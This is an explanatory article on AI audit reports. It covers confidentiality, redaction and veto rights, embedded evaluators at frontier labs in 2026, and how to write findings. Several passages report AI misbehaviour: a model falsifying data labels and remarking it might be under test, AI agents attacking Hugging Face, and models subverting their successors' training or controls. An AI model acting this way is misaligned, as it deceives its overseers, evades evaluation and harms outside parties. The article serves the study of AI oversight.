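# Internal and public audit reports for AI systems: confidentiality, tracking of fixes and the auditor's role in proposing them

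## AI audits and the reports they produce

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against criteria set beforehand. The auditor carries out the audit, and the auditee is the company or public body being examined. A finding is the auditor's written record of an observed failure to meet a criterion. An audit usually produces a detailed report for the auditee and a shorter one for the public. How much of the detailed report is made public depends on contracts, the law and the auditee's willingness to disclose it.

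Organisations undergo audits for different reasons. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists compliance with regulations, certification, checks on a designer's claims, supervision of an organisation's own practices and the search for vulnerabilities. It compares AI with the American car industry, where regulators test vehicles against safety and emissions rules and check the fuel economy figures that manufacturers must disclose. Some audits examine what a system has already done, while others take place before release or test how a system would behave in conditions it has not yet encountered.

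### Audits, evaluations and attestations

There is no single accepted definition of an AI audit. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines it as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria. The agency accepts that companies can audit themselves but reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. It allows an auditor either to verify only the developer's claims or to assess whether the system deserves trust regardless of those claims. A reader may learn little from a clean result in the narrower kind of audit, which can confirm that the developer ran the safety test it advertised without checking whether the test was any good.

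A model evaluation is one part of an audit. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses the term for the assessment run on the model during the audit. It can be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score), a red-teaming exercise in which people try to make the model misbehave, or a study of how much the model helps a person do something dangerous. The score alone does not determine whether the system passes, because someone still has to set the threshold and check that the tested version is the one in use.

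*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, to cover any activity that measures or analyses AI models, systems or the organisations operating them. A review of a company's safety committee would therefore count as an evaluation, though not as a model evaluation. Verification means confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. The audits the paper describes include both evaluation and verification.

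Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, follows an international standard in defining an attestation as the issue of a statement, after a review, that something has met specified requirements. The US Government Accountability Office's standards for government auditors, in *Types of GAGAS Engagements*, describe a similar process called an "examination", in which auditors gather enough evidence to give an opinion on whether the subject matter conforms to the criteria. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the "criterion audit" in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), where the criteria must be precise enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each.

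An attestation gives the reader a signed conclusion but no advice on how to change the system. An audit can stop there, or it can also explain what went wrong and how to fix it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers to call this broader work "assurance" rather than "audit", arguing that "audit" suggests a punitive inspection after something has failed, while "assurance" suggests continuing improvement.

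### Who the auditors are

Cen and Alur sort auditors by who hired them. An internal auditor comes from within the organisation being audited. An external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires, usually under a contract that fixes the scope of the work. A third-party auditor is not hired by the organisation. This group includes regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, provided the organisation is not paying them.

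Other writers use these terms differently, and the confusion is worst when a company pays an outside firm to audit it, which is the most common arrangement. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes that firm as a second-party auditor and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. Under the convention in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), the same firm is a third party, because a second-party audit is one carried out by a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency checking a product it is buying.

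| Who does the work | Cen and Alur | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | *Outsider Oversight* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Internal | First-party | First-party |
| A firm that the company hires | External | Second-party | Third-party, though perhaps not "external" |
| A non-profit with no contract | Third-party | Third-party | Outside oversight, not conventionally an audit |

A company that advertises a "third-party audit" may therefore mean that it chose and paid the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also use "third-party" for auditors whom the auditee may pay, and they ask for disclosure of financial relationships and for other ways of funding the audits. Cen and Alur's terms are the easiest to apply because a reader only needs to find out who hired the auditor.

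The word "internal" is also ambiguous, because it describes who carries out an audit but who reads a report. Outsiders can therefore write internal reports, and *Audit Cards* mentions private evaluation reports that third parties produce for AI companies. A company's own audit staff is called its internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes this function as reporting directly to the board and dates the discipline to the 1930s. A company may outsource the whole function to a contractor, so even an internal audit may be done by outsiders.

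According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results with them. Hiring an outside firm partly addresses the doubts about credibility and independence, but it doesn't make companies share the results unless the contract provides for publication.

### The European checklist and its three reports

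*Checklist for AI Auditing*, by the consultant Gemma Galdon Clavell, sets out a method for auditing AI systems and the paperwork involved. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, commissioned it at the request of the Spanish authority, through a programme that gives regulators access to outside experts. Its stated submission date is January 2023. The Board published it on 27 June 2024, together with proposals for AI information leaflets and a visual scoring label, according to *The European Data Protection Board Published the Results*, by the law firm Steptoe.

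The document is useful for how specific it is, but it is not official guidance and binds nobody. On the project's web page, *AI Auditing*, the EDPB states that it did not produce the document and that the views in it do not necessarily reflect the Board's position. The text also predates the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024.

Galdon Clavell's audits are meant for systems that make decisions about individuals or groups, in fields such as hiring, health, education and fraud detection. She wants the auditor to examine the system where it operates, with its real data and the people it affects. The auditor starts with a model card, which describes the system's purpose, training data and testing, then maps how the algorithm fits into the wider technology and the final decision, looks for points where bias could enter, and tests for it. Two of the simplest tests compare the rates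 at which two groups receive an outcome. The risk difference is one rate minus the other (p1 − p2), and the risk ratio is one divided by the other (p1/p2). In an optional last stage, the adversarial audit, the auditor collects evidence from outside, for instance by interviewing users or creating fake profiles, partly to check that the information the auditee provided was complete and accurate.

The auditee must keep every document the two sides exchange. The auditor keeps copies only if both agree, so an auditor who doesn't get this agreement at the start could later have few records beyond the finished reports.

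The internal report, "with mitigation measures and annexes", is the fullest of those reports. It records the process, the problems that the auditor identified, and the mitigations, which are changes that the auditee has made or could make to remove or reduce those problems. Galdon Clavell does not list what belongs in the annexes, but they would probably include test results and supporting documents. The most important readers are those who can change the system, namely its developers, their managers and, in serious cases, the board. They need a good deal of detail to decide what to repair, in what order, and whether to keep the system running in the meantime. For example, an engineer could not work out what to repair knowing only that a tool "showed some disparity between groups".

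The public report describes the system, the audit method, the improvements the auditee has made and any further recommendations. It must also propose the frequency, methods and metrics of follow-up audits. Galdon Clavell expects regulators and wider society to use audit reports to judge how systems work, and buyers to use them to compare vendors. A regulator reading one has to decide whether to investigate, a buyer whether to sign the contract, and a person the system turned down whether to challenge the decision.

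Her list for the public report oddly omits "issues identified", which appears only in the contents of the internal report. An auditor could follow the list exactly and publish the repairs without naming the faults. She probably didn't intend this, and it is hard to describe a repair without revealing something about the fault, but the wording allows it.

Periodic reports cover the follow-up audits. Each must refer to the initial audit report and give access to it, if it is still relevant. Each must also provide guarantees that the developers have continued to test for bias, carry out mitigations and control the system's impact. Readers use these reports to decide whether to keep relying on the earlier conclusion. "Guarantees" seems a strong word for what an auditor who visits only occasionally can offer, especially when the system may change between visits.

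Galdon Clavell writes, "Audits should always result in a public document." Her introduction is more guarded, calling auditing a tool for transparency *if* its results are public. She adds that nobody has to publish the internal report, so the auditee may keep it private but does not have to. For periodic reports, the auditor and auditee may agree to produce an internal and a public version, depending on how complex the system is. She does not say what happens if they agree on only one.

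Her account of the auditor's job departs furthest from attestation. She writes that algorithmic auditors, unlike financial auditors, "do engage in proposing solutions", monitor how the auditee carries them out and report on the final results. She cites no source for this contrast, but she clearly wants the person who finds a fault to stay involved until the auditee has dealt with it.

### Why one document rarely serves both audiences

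If an auditor finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards, the developer's engineers need the exact steps, but publishing them would help people misuse the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them. They recommend full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with summarised or redacted versions for everyone else. Other organisations also need to withhold information. Galdon Clavell's checklist, for example, opens with a notice that the Board may remove passages from such documents to protect personal data or commercial interests.

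An auditee can also use confidentiality to hide an embarrassing finding, and someone who reads only the short version can't directly tell whether this has happened. How much auditees should be able to keep confidential is still disputed. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets.

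### From biased decisions to frontier developers

Early AI audits dealt mostly with unfair treatment by systems already in use. Verma and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined it in 2016 and reported systematic bias against defendants of colour. The journalists worked without a contract, so the only report was the public one. Separate internal and public reports become an issue once an auditor has access inside the company. Lawmakers soon began to require audits that depend on the auditee's cooperation. Examples include a 2021 New York City law on hiring tools and the EU's 2022 law on large online platforms.

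Scrutiny of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, developed differently, starting with tests of dangerous abilities. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues cited outside assessments of dangerous capabilities by METR, of scheming and deception by Apollo Research, and of cyberattack skills by Irregular. They found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks.

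A month later, Brundage and colleagues argued for auditing the whole company. They argue that testing only the released product misses part of the risk, because a model can cause harm without being released if staff use it internally or someone steals it. They propose four assurance levels, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. The first corresponds to the best current practice. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

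The contents of an internal report depend on what the auditor examines. In Galdon Clavell's account, the auditor studies one system and its effects on people. An auditor of a frontier developer may also read governance records, interview staff and inspect the security around unreleased models. Much of that material is harder to publish than a table of hiring rates.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing embedded evaluators inside frontier companies, meaning outsiders who work within a developer and have almost as much access as an employee. Six days later more than 100 signatories backed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on every frontier company to do this. The signatories want evaluators to examine the models and also training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices, and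 significant incidents of real-world harm.

Jacek Krywko reported that month, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that nobody has yet agreed on what a rigorous audit of this kind involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told him that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo also worries that evaluators who share an office and a bar with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

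OpenAI's first version of the arrangement, announced on 16 November, gives only limited access of that sort. Staff from four outside organisations are to serve as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

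## Agreeing on access, confidentiality and the right to publish

Most of the restrictions on OpenAI's assessors are terms the two sides settled before the work began. An auditor has the most bargaining power at that stage, because the company wants the audit and the auditor can still decline. After signing a confidentiality agreement and seeing the evidence, the auditor can publish only what the agreement allows. The contract therefore largely determines how closely the public report can follow the internal one.

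### Scope and access

The scope sets what the auditor will examine and which questions the audit will answer. It can cover one version of a model, a set of claims by the developer, or the company's practices as a whole. Testing one version is cheapest and gives the most clear-cut result, but Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that it misses too much. A model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor, and much of the risk depends on the company's controls rather than the model. Apollo's example is the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose well before the final version, which is the one outsiders usually got to test.

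A scope built on claims is more precise. OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors on 22 September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, together with the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into one argument that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's claims. With this kind of scope, both sides can tell when the work is finished, and readers know what the conclusion refers to. But the developer writes the claims, so the auditor may never examine a danger that the developer overlooked or preferred not to mention.

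OpenAI's plan for METR, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is a compromise. OpenAI picked the run to be examined, its largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards). But within that run and the agreed access, METR would set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed.

The contract should also specify how long the auditor has for testing. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it remarked that it might be undergoing a test. Because of these remarks and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

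An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access lets the auditor look inside the model to learn why it produced an answer. Apollo Research and its academic co-authors argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. In its September principles, OpenAI offers "grey box" access, which is somewhere between the two, for testing safeguards.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of one auditor's access. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering). They can also read selected internal tests, a large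 number of transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

A fixed list like this helps the company plan its security, but auditors often learn what they need only after they start. So Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This seems sensible for a company that won't promise open-ended access, since it keeps control of its systems but any refusals are made public.

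### Confidentiality

An auditor who sees source code, personal data or unreleased models will almost always have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The main choice is whether it covers all non-public information or only listed categories, such as model weights or customer records. The broad version is easier to apply and avoids arguments over individual items. But nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so a broad agreement would cover most of the content of their findings. A list takes longer to negotiate but leaves the auditor free to discuss anything not on it.

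The agreement should also name the people the auditor may always speak to freely. Transluce, for example, will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Some such exception to confidentiality seems essential, because without one an auditor who found something alarming might be able to tell only the managers responsible for it.

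*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that confidentiality has to protect evaluators as well as model owners, and considers cryptographic and hardware-based ways to do this. A developer that learns an auditor's test questions could train its model to pass the test. A contract can forbid this, but the auditor would have trouble detecting a breach.

Conversations with employees are harder to handle. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. (The two sides call this confirmation an "attestation", although here the auditee gives it, not the auditor.) The rule has a fair reason, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm an accurate but embarrassing remark. If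 OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that embedded staff will carry secrets to a rival. Reuters reported in October that the measures under discussion included having lab employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone from being embedded at one lab while working at another. An observer could stop an evaluator from copying files or wandering into unrelated projects. But employees will probably be less candid in front of a colleague who reports to management, and the observer would also learn what the auditors suspect and how they test for it. Limiting observers to the rooms or systems that hold the most sensitive material would partly avoid these problems.

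The case for banning work at two labs is stronger for individuals than for whole organisations. People can't forget what they saw at one company when they advise another. Few organisations can do this work, and a ban would stop them from comparing labs, which is one of the more useful things they could do. METR put six people into Anthropic in October, and OpenAI named METR as an assessor in November, so if either company imposed a ban, it probably covers individuals only. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which are presumably waiting times before an evaluator can move to a competitor.

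### Commenting, redacting and approving

Companies often ask to "review" a report before publication, which can mean any of three different rights. A right to comment lets the auditee read the draft and point out factual errors, while the auditor decides what to change. A right to redact lets the auditee remove confidential passages, but not rewrite the rest. A right to approve, or veto, means nothing is published without the auditee's consent, and the auditee can withhold it without claiming that anything is confidential.

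Suppose an auditor writes that a lending tool rejected a fifth of qualified applicants, and names the variables responsible. A right to comment lets the lender show that the auditor miscounted and the true share was a sixth. A right to redact lets it remove the names of the variables, which a competitor might copy. A right to approve lets it keep the error rate from the public.

It is reasonable to give the company a right to comment, because auditors can misread records and a company can easily dismiss a report that contains mistakes. The auditor should still keep the final decision and tell readers what kind of changes the comments led to.

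A veto is much harder to justify in an audit meant for the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, disclosed that Anthropic could block their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and after its feedback METR made only minor edits to wording, clarity and methodology, without changing any conclusions. This is reassuring about that one review, but such disclosures can't tell readers about the reviews a company blocks, because those are never published. An auditor who hopes to work for the company again may also soften a draft without being asked.

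A company's power over a report can range from commenting to vetoing, depending largely on how the contract defines the right to redact. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which is very broad. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is useful, although a company will seldom say it wants something removed because it is embarrassing. In both cases OpenAI "requests" redactions, which might mean the auditor can refuse. Transluce has a procedure for disputing them, but its announcement does not specify who makes the final decision.

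Agreements also differ in how much the auditor may disclose about redactions. Under the weakest, the auditor may say only that the company removed something. It is more useful to add whether the conclusions depend on the missing material, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the company deleted a server name or a test result. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect readers' ability to assess its conclusions. Companies lose little by agreeing to this, since a well-written statement reveals no secret and protects them from the suspicion that they removed more than they did.

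### Deadlines and disagreements

A company's right to review a draft needs a deadline, or the company can delay the report indefinitely without ever refusing publication. The simplest solution is a fixed number of days, after which the auditor may publish if the company has not replied. Transluce's announcement says that OpenAI receives the report "in advance of release" but does not specify a number of days.

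Companies also want time to repair faults before outsiders learn of them, and OpenAI's September principles provide for this. This is reasonable when publication would help an attacker. But checking a draft for errors might take a week or two, while retraining a model could take months, so separate deadlines for the two would work better than a single one. The auditor could then publish most of the report on time and hold back only the dangerous details until the company has fixed the fault.

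The parties should also decide in advance how to resolve disputes. Transluce must first take disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the Committee directly if that doesn't help. The Committee is separate from the staff whose work Transluce is examining, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. An outside arbitrator would be more independent, but slower, and would need clearance to see the disputed material. In either case, auditors need the right to stop work and explain publicly why. Otherwise, a company could refuse access halfway through and keep telling people that an audit was under way.

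### The autumn 2026 negotiations

Both companies made public promises about access and publication. Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised them "employee-like access". According to NPR, he did so after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field.

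Both had privately sought control over what was published, according to the Reuters report of 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks who declined to be named. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the labs, said that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. If a new training method makes a model both more capable and harder to control, for example, the evidence of danger is also a trade secret. Goodwill alone won't remove this difficulty. Reuters adds that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, so a good deal of money depends on keeping such secrets.

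Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that, according to the sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and findings and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

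Anthropic's reason for treating new evaluators differently has some merit, since a firm that has never studied a frontier model may well misread what it finds. But a right to comment would address that risk without letting Anthropic block a report. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, readers will see only what Anthropic has approved.

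The first half of Anthropic's answer is also hard to reconcile with the veto that Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed a week later. METR is an established evaluator. Anthropic may have been describing its practice rather than its contractual rights, since it did not interfere with that review. The reviewers began before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

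OpenAI's answer leaves a smaller gap. If evaluators can disclose only large cuts, someone has to decide what counts as large, and deleting one number can matter more than deleting ten pages. The terms for Transluce and Apollo a month later are better on this point because they refer to the effect on the conclusions rather than the amount of text.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories.

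METR had published its own approach to risk assessment on 14 October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the part on transparency reserves METR's right to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. These terms are compatible with Anthropic's, which give Anthropic the final decision on what is sensitive, and they make sure that readers learn when that decision has affected the evidence. Neither set of terms allows METR to overrule Anthropic on a particular passage.

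The categories may also be wider than the announcement suggests, because METR describes Anthropic's right in that assessment as covering "any non-public information". METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. An auditor can therefore have full control over its conclusions and still be unable to show readers why they should believe them.

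Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. METR also works on site, but it is there because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas bank examiners work for a public authority that can compel a bank to cooperate. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

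The table compares these terms with those of METR's earlier review and of the two OpenAI pilots.

| Arrangement | What the company can remove | Its power over publication | What the auditor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | Any part | Full veto | METR disclosed the veto and that Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Material in predefined categories, as Anthropic interprets them | No veto over findings | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depend on it |
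| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | No results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, on request, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can withhold the confirmation Apollo needs to publish what employees said | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

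Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It will examine at least one such model, and if the worst behaviour turns up there, only OpenAI and the Committee will read about it. Goodfire, the fourth organisation in OpenAI's programme, writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

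### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months inside OpenAI investigating "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. The plan covers training, evaluations and internal use, "with scoped rules of access".

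OpenAI's version, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists four claims for Apollo to assess in two stages: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints (versions saved during training), relevant data and records, and researchers who could explain them.

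Early in December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Two small news sites reported the exchange. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had, as he saw it, tried to influence a decision during the talks. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had acted on safety and not just talked about it.

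The disagreement seems to be about what "initial" meant. Chen may mean that Apollo would start with a small part of training and get more later, which is consistent with a two-stage assessment, whereas Meinke understood the small part to be everything. OpenAI's published text supports Apollo in that OpenAI promised models, in the plural, even for the first stage. But OpenAI specified access for that stage only, and words such as "selected" and "relevant" let it decide how much to give. In any case, studying one part of one model's training would not be enough to judge whether models had attempted subversion during internal use.

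Nightingale, the safety group that had already criticised the programme, sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it said Apollo had less access than OpenAI had announced, and too little for the claims it was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said even before the dispute that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo understandably went ahead anyway, since refusing would have left it with no access and a pilot can lead to better access later. Transluce, for instance, intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, though it has not settled the details with OpenAI.

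In OpenAI's defence, the company invited capable critics in. According to NPR, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote on X that the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz thinks the programme deserves credit because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. He finds it plausible that the programme meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but not that it meets Altman's September promise.

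The talks were continuing on 5 December. Apollo had secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so it will be able to tell readers which questions it couldn't answer. Chen's complaint suggests that the two sides had different ideas about when Apollo could start doing so. The contract would have settled this if it had said whether auditors may discuss access during the work or only in their report.

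### Recognising bad terms

Outsiders rarely see the contract, but they can often infer its weak points from what the parties publish. An undefined scope is the easiest to spot. If an announcement gives the auditor a broad subject, such as "alignment", and promises "relevant" access without naming models, periods or documents, the company can narrow the work later without breaking its word. By contrast, Jurkovic and colleagues opened their review by explaining that it was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, making clear that it was not an inspection of the company.

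Open-ended review is harder to detect because usually no report appears. If a report gives the dates when testing ended and when it was published, readers can compare them. A long gap may only mean that the company was fixing something dangerous, but then the auditor should be able to say so. When a company advertises an audit and no report follows for a year, the most likely explanations are that the review had no deadline or that the company had a veto.

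Silence about redactions is the most misleading of these signs, because readers can't tell whether nothing was cut or the auditor had no right to mention the cuts. The auditor can resolve this with one sentence saying whether anything was cut, if it negotiated the right to include one. Transluce plans to go further and document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If auditors generally included such statements, readers could reasonably treat a missing one as a warning.

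## Writing the internal report

The internal report should give the auditee everything it needs to understand and repair the system, whatever the contract lets outsiders read. Most of this information is in the findings. Managers can agree with a vague finding and then do nothing about it, so auditors write findings in a fixed form that makes this harder.

### The parts of a finding

The form comes from older kinds of auditing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, tells government auditors to work out the criteria, condition, cause and effect of a finding. The criterion is the requirement, and the condition is what the auditor observed. The cause explains the difference between the two, and the effect is the harm that has followed or could follow. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training guide, adds a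 recommendation, which may be based on the cause. For example, an auditor who doesn't know why a chatbot reveals personal data can recommend little beyond preventing the disclosures.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) are written for companies' own audit staff, but outside auditors could use most of them. Evidence must be relevant, reliable and sufficient, where "sufficient" means that another competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. Auditors must rank each finding by significance, which depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. They must also name the people responsible for dealing with it and give a planned completion date, because often no one takes responsibility for a finding addressed to "the company".

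Gomez and colleagues give an invented example of an audit finding at a frontier AI developer, which they rate as medium risk. The company's incident logs don't keep enough of each conversation for investigators to work out what went wrong, because the standard retention rules delete key data before an investigation begins. This makes it more likely that an incident will happen again. The auditors recommend treating flagged sessions differently, possibly by keeping their data for 90 days. The finding also lists a security team as the owner, a deadline in the first quarter and management's response, which is subject to legal review.

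This is a clear and compact finding, but it has no separate criterion. How much context is "sufficient" is a matter of opinion, so an engineer who thinks the present logs are adequate could reject the finding without disputing its facts. There would be much less to argue about if the company's own policy said that investigators must be able to reconstruct any flagged conversation. AI auditors are especially likely to leave out the criterion because the field has few agreed standards. The Institute of Internal Auditors sensibly requires auditors to identify better criteria, in discussion with the board or senior management, when the existing ones are inadequate. They should do so before testing, or managers may suspect that they chose the criteria to fit the result.

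### An early framework for AI

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out an early procedure for auditing an AI system from inside the company before launch. They describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and think an industry that releases products quickly needs to slow down in this way.

Their procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). The auditors first establish what the system is for, which principles it should meet and whom it might harm. They then interview the people building it and start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail. Next they collect documents such as the model card and a datasheet on the training data, and sometimes make the product team write the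 missing ones. In testing, they try to provoke the failures on their list and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. Finally, they compare the results with the principles and draw up a mitigation plan with the engineers.

All the paperwork goes into an "algorithmic design history file", modelled on the file that makers of medical devices must keep. The audit report summarises this file, so readers can finish the report in a reasonable time, and anyone who doubts a conclusion can trace it to the original records.

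Raji and colleagues try the method on two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors find that almost 78% of the people in its training data are 45 or younger, and suggest retraining it on more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off by default. The other is a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where a missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family. Raji and colleagues think the company might have to stall or cancel this project. An internal report must be able to conclude that a project should be stalled or cancelled, even though the product team will prefer a list of repairs.

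The criterion is again the weak point, because the audit measures a system against the company's own AI principles, and principles such as "justice" are too vague to determine whether it passes. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity the results for different groups must be, but can only suggest that the field develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also admit that internal auditors share the company's interests, and warn against audits that merely manage its reputation.

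The mitigation plan of 2020 ranks the problems that engineers can fix, but later guidance is firmer about who has to act. The Institute of Internal Auditors now requires a name and date for each finding. Gomez and colleagues extend the audit beyond the product to the systems around it, such as access controls and incident response, and to the company's governance. They also want auditors to be open about weak evidence by offering only "limited" rather than "reasonable" assurance when the company has restricted their access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to report the results of their risk management assessments to the board or an equivalent body.

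### A finding about a hiring tool

Numerical thresholds for AI are still rare, but hiring has had one for decades. Under the US government's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, enforcement agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose that a company uses an AI tool to decide which applicants a recruiter will see. The auditor examines its decisions on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool advanced 400 of the men (40%) and 280 of the women (28%). The difference is 12 percentage points. The impact ratio, which New York City's rules on hiring tools also use, divides the lower rate by the higher one:

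0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70

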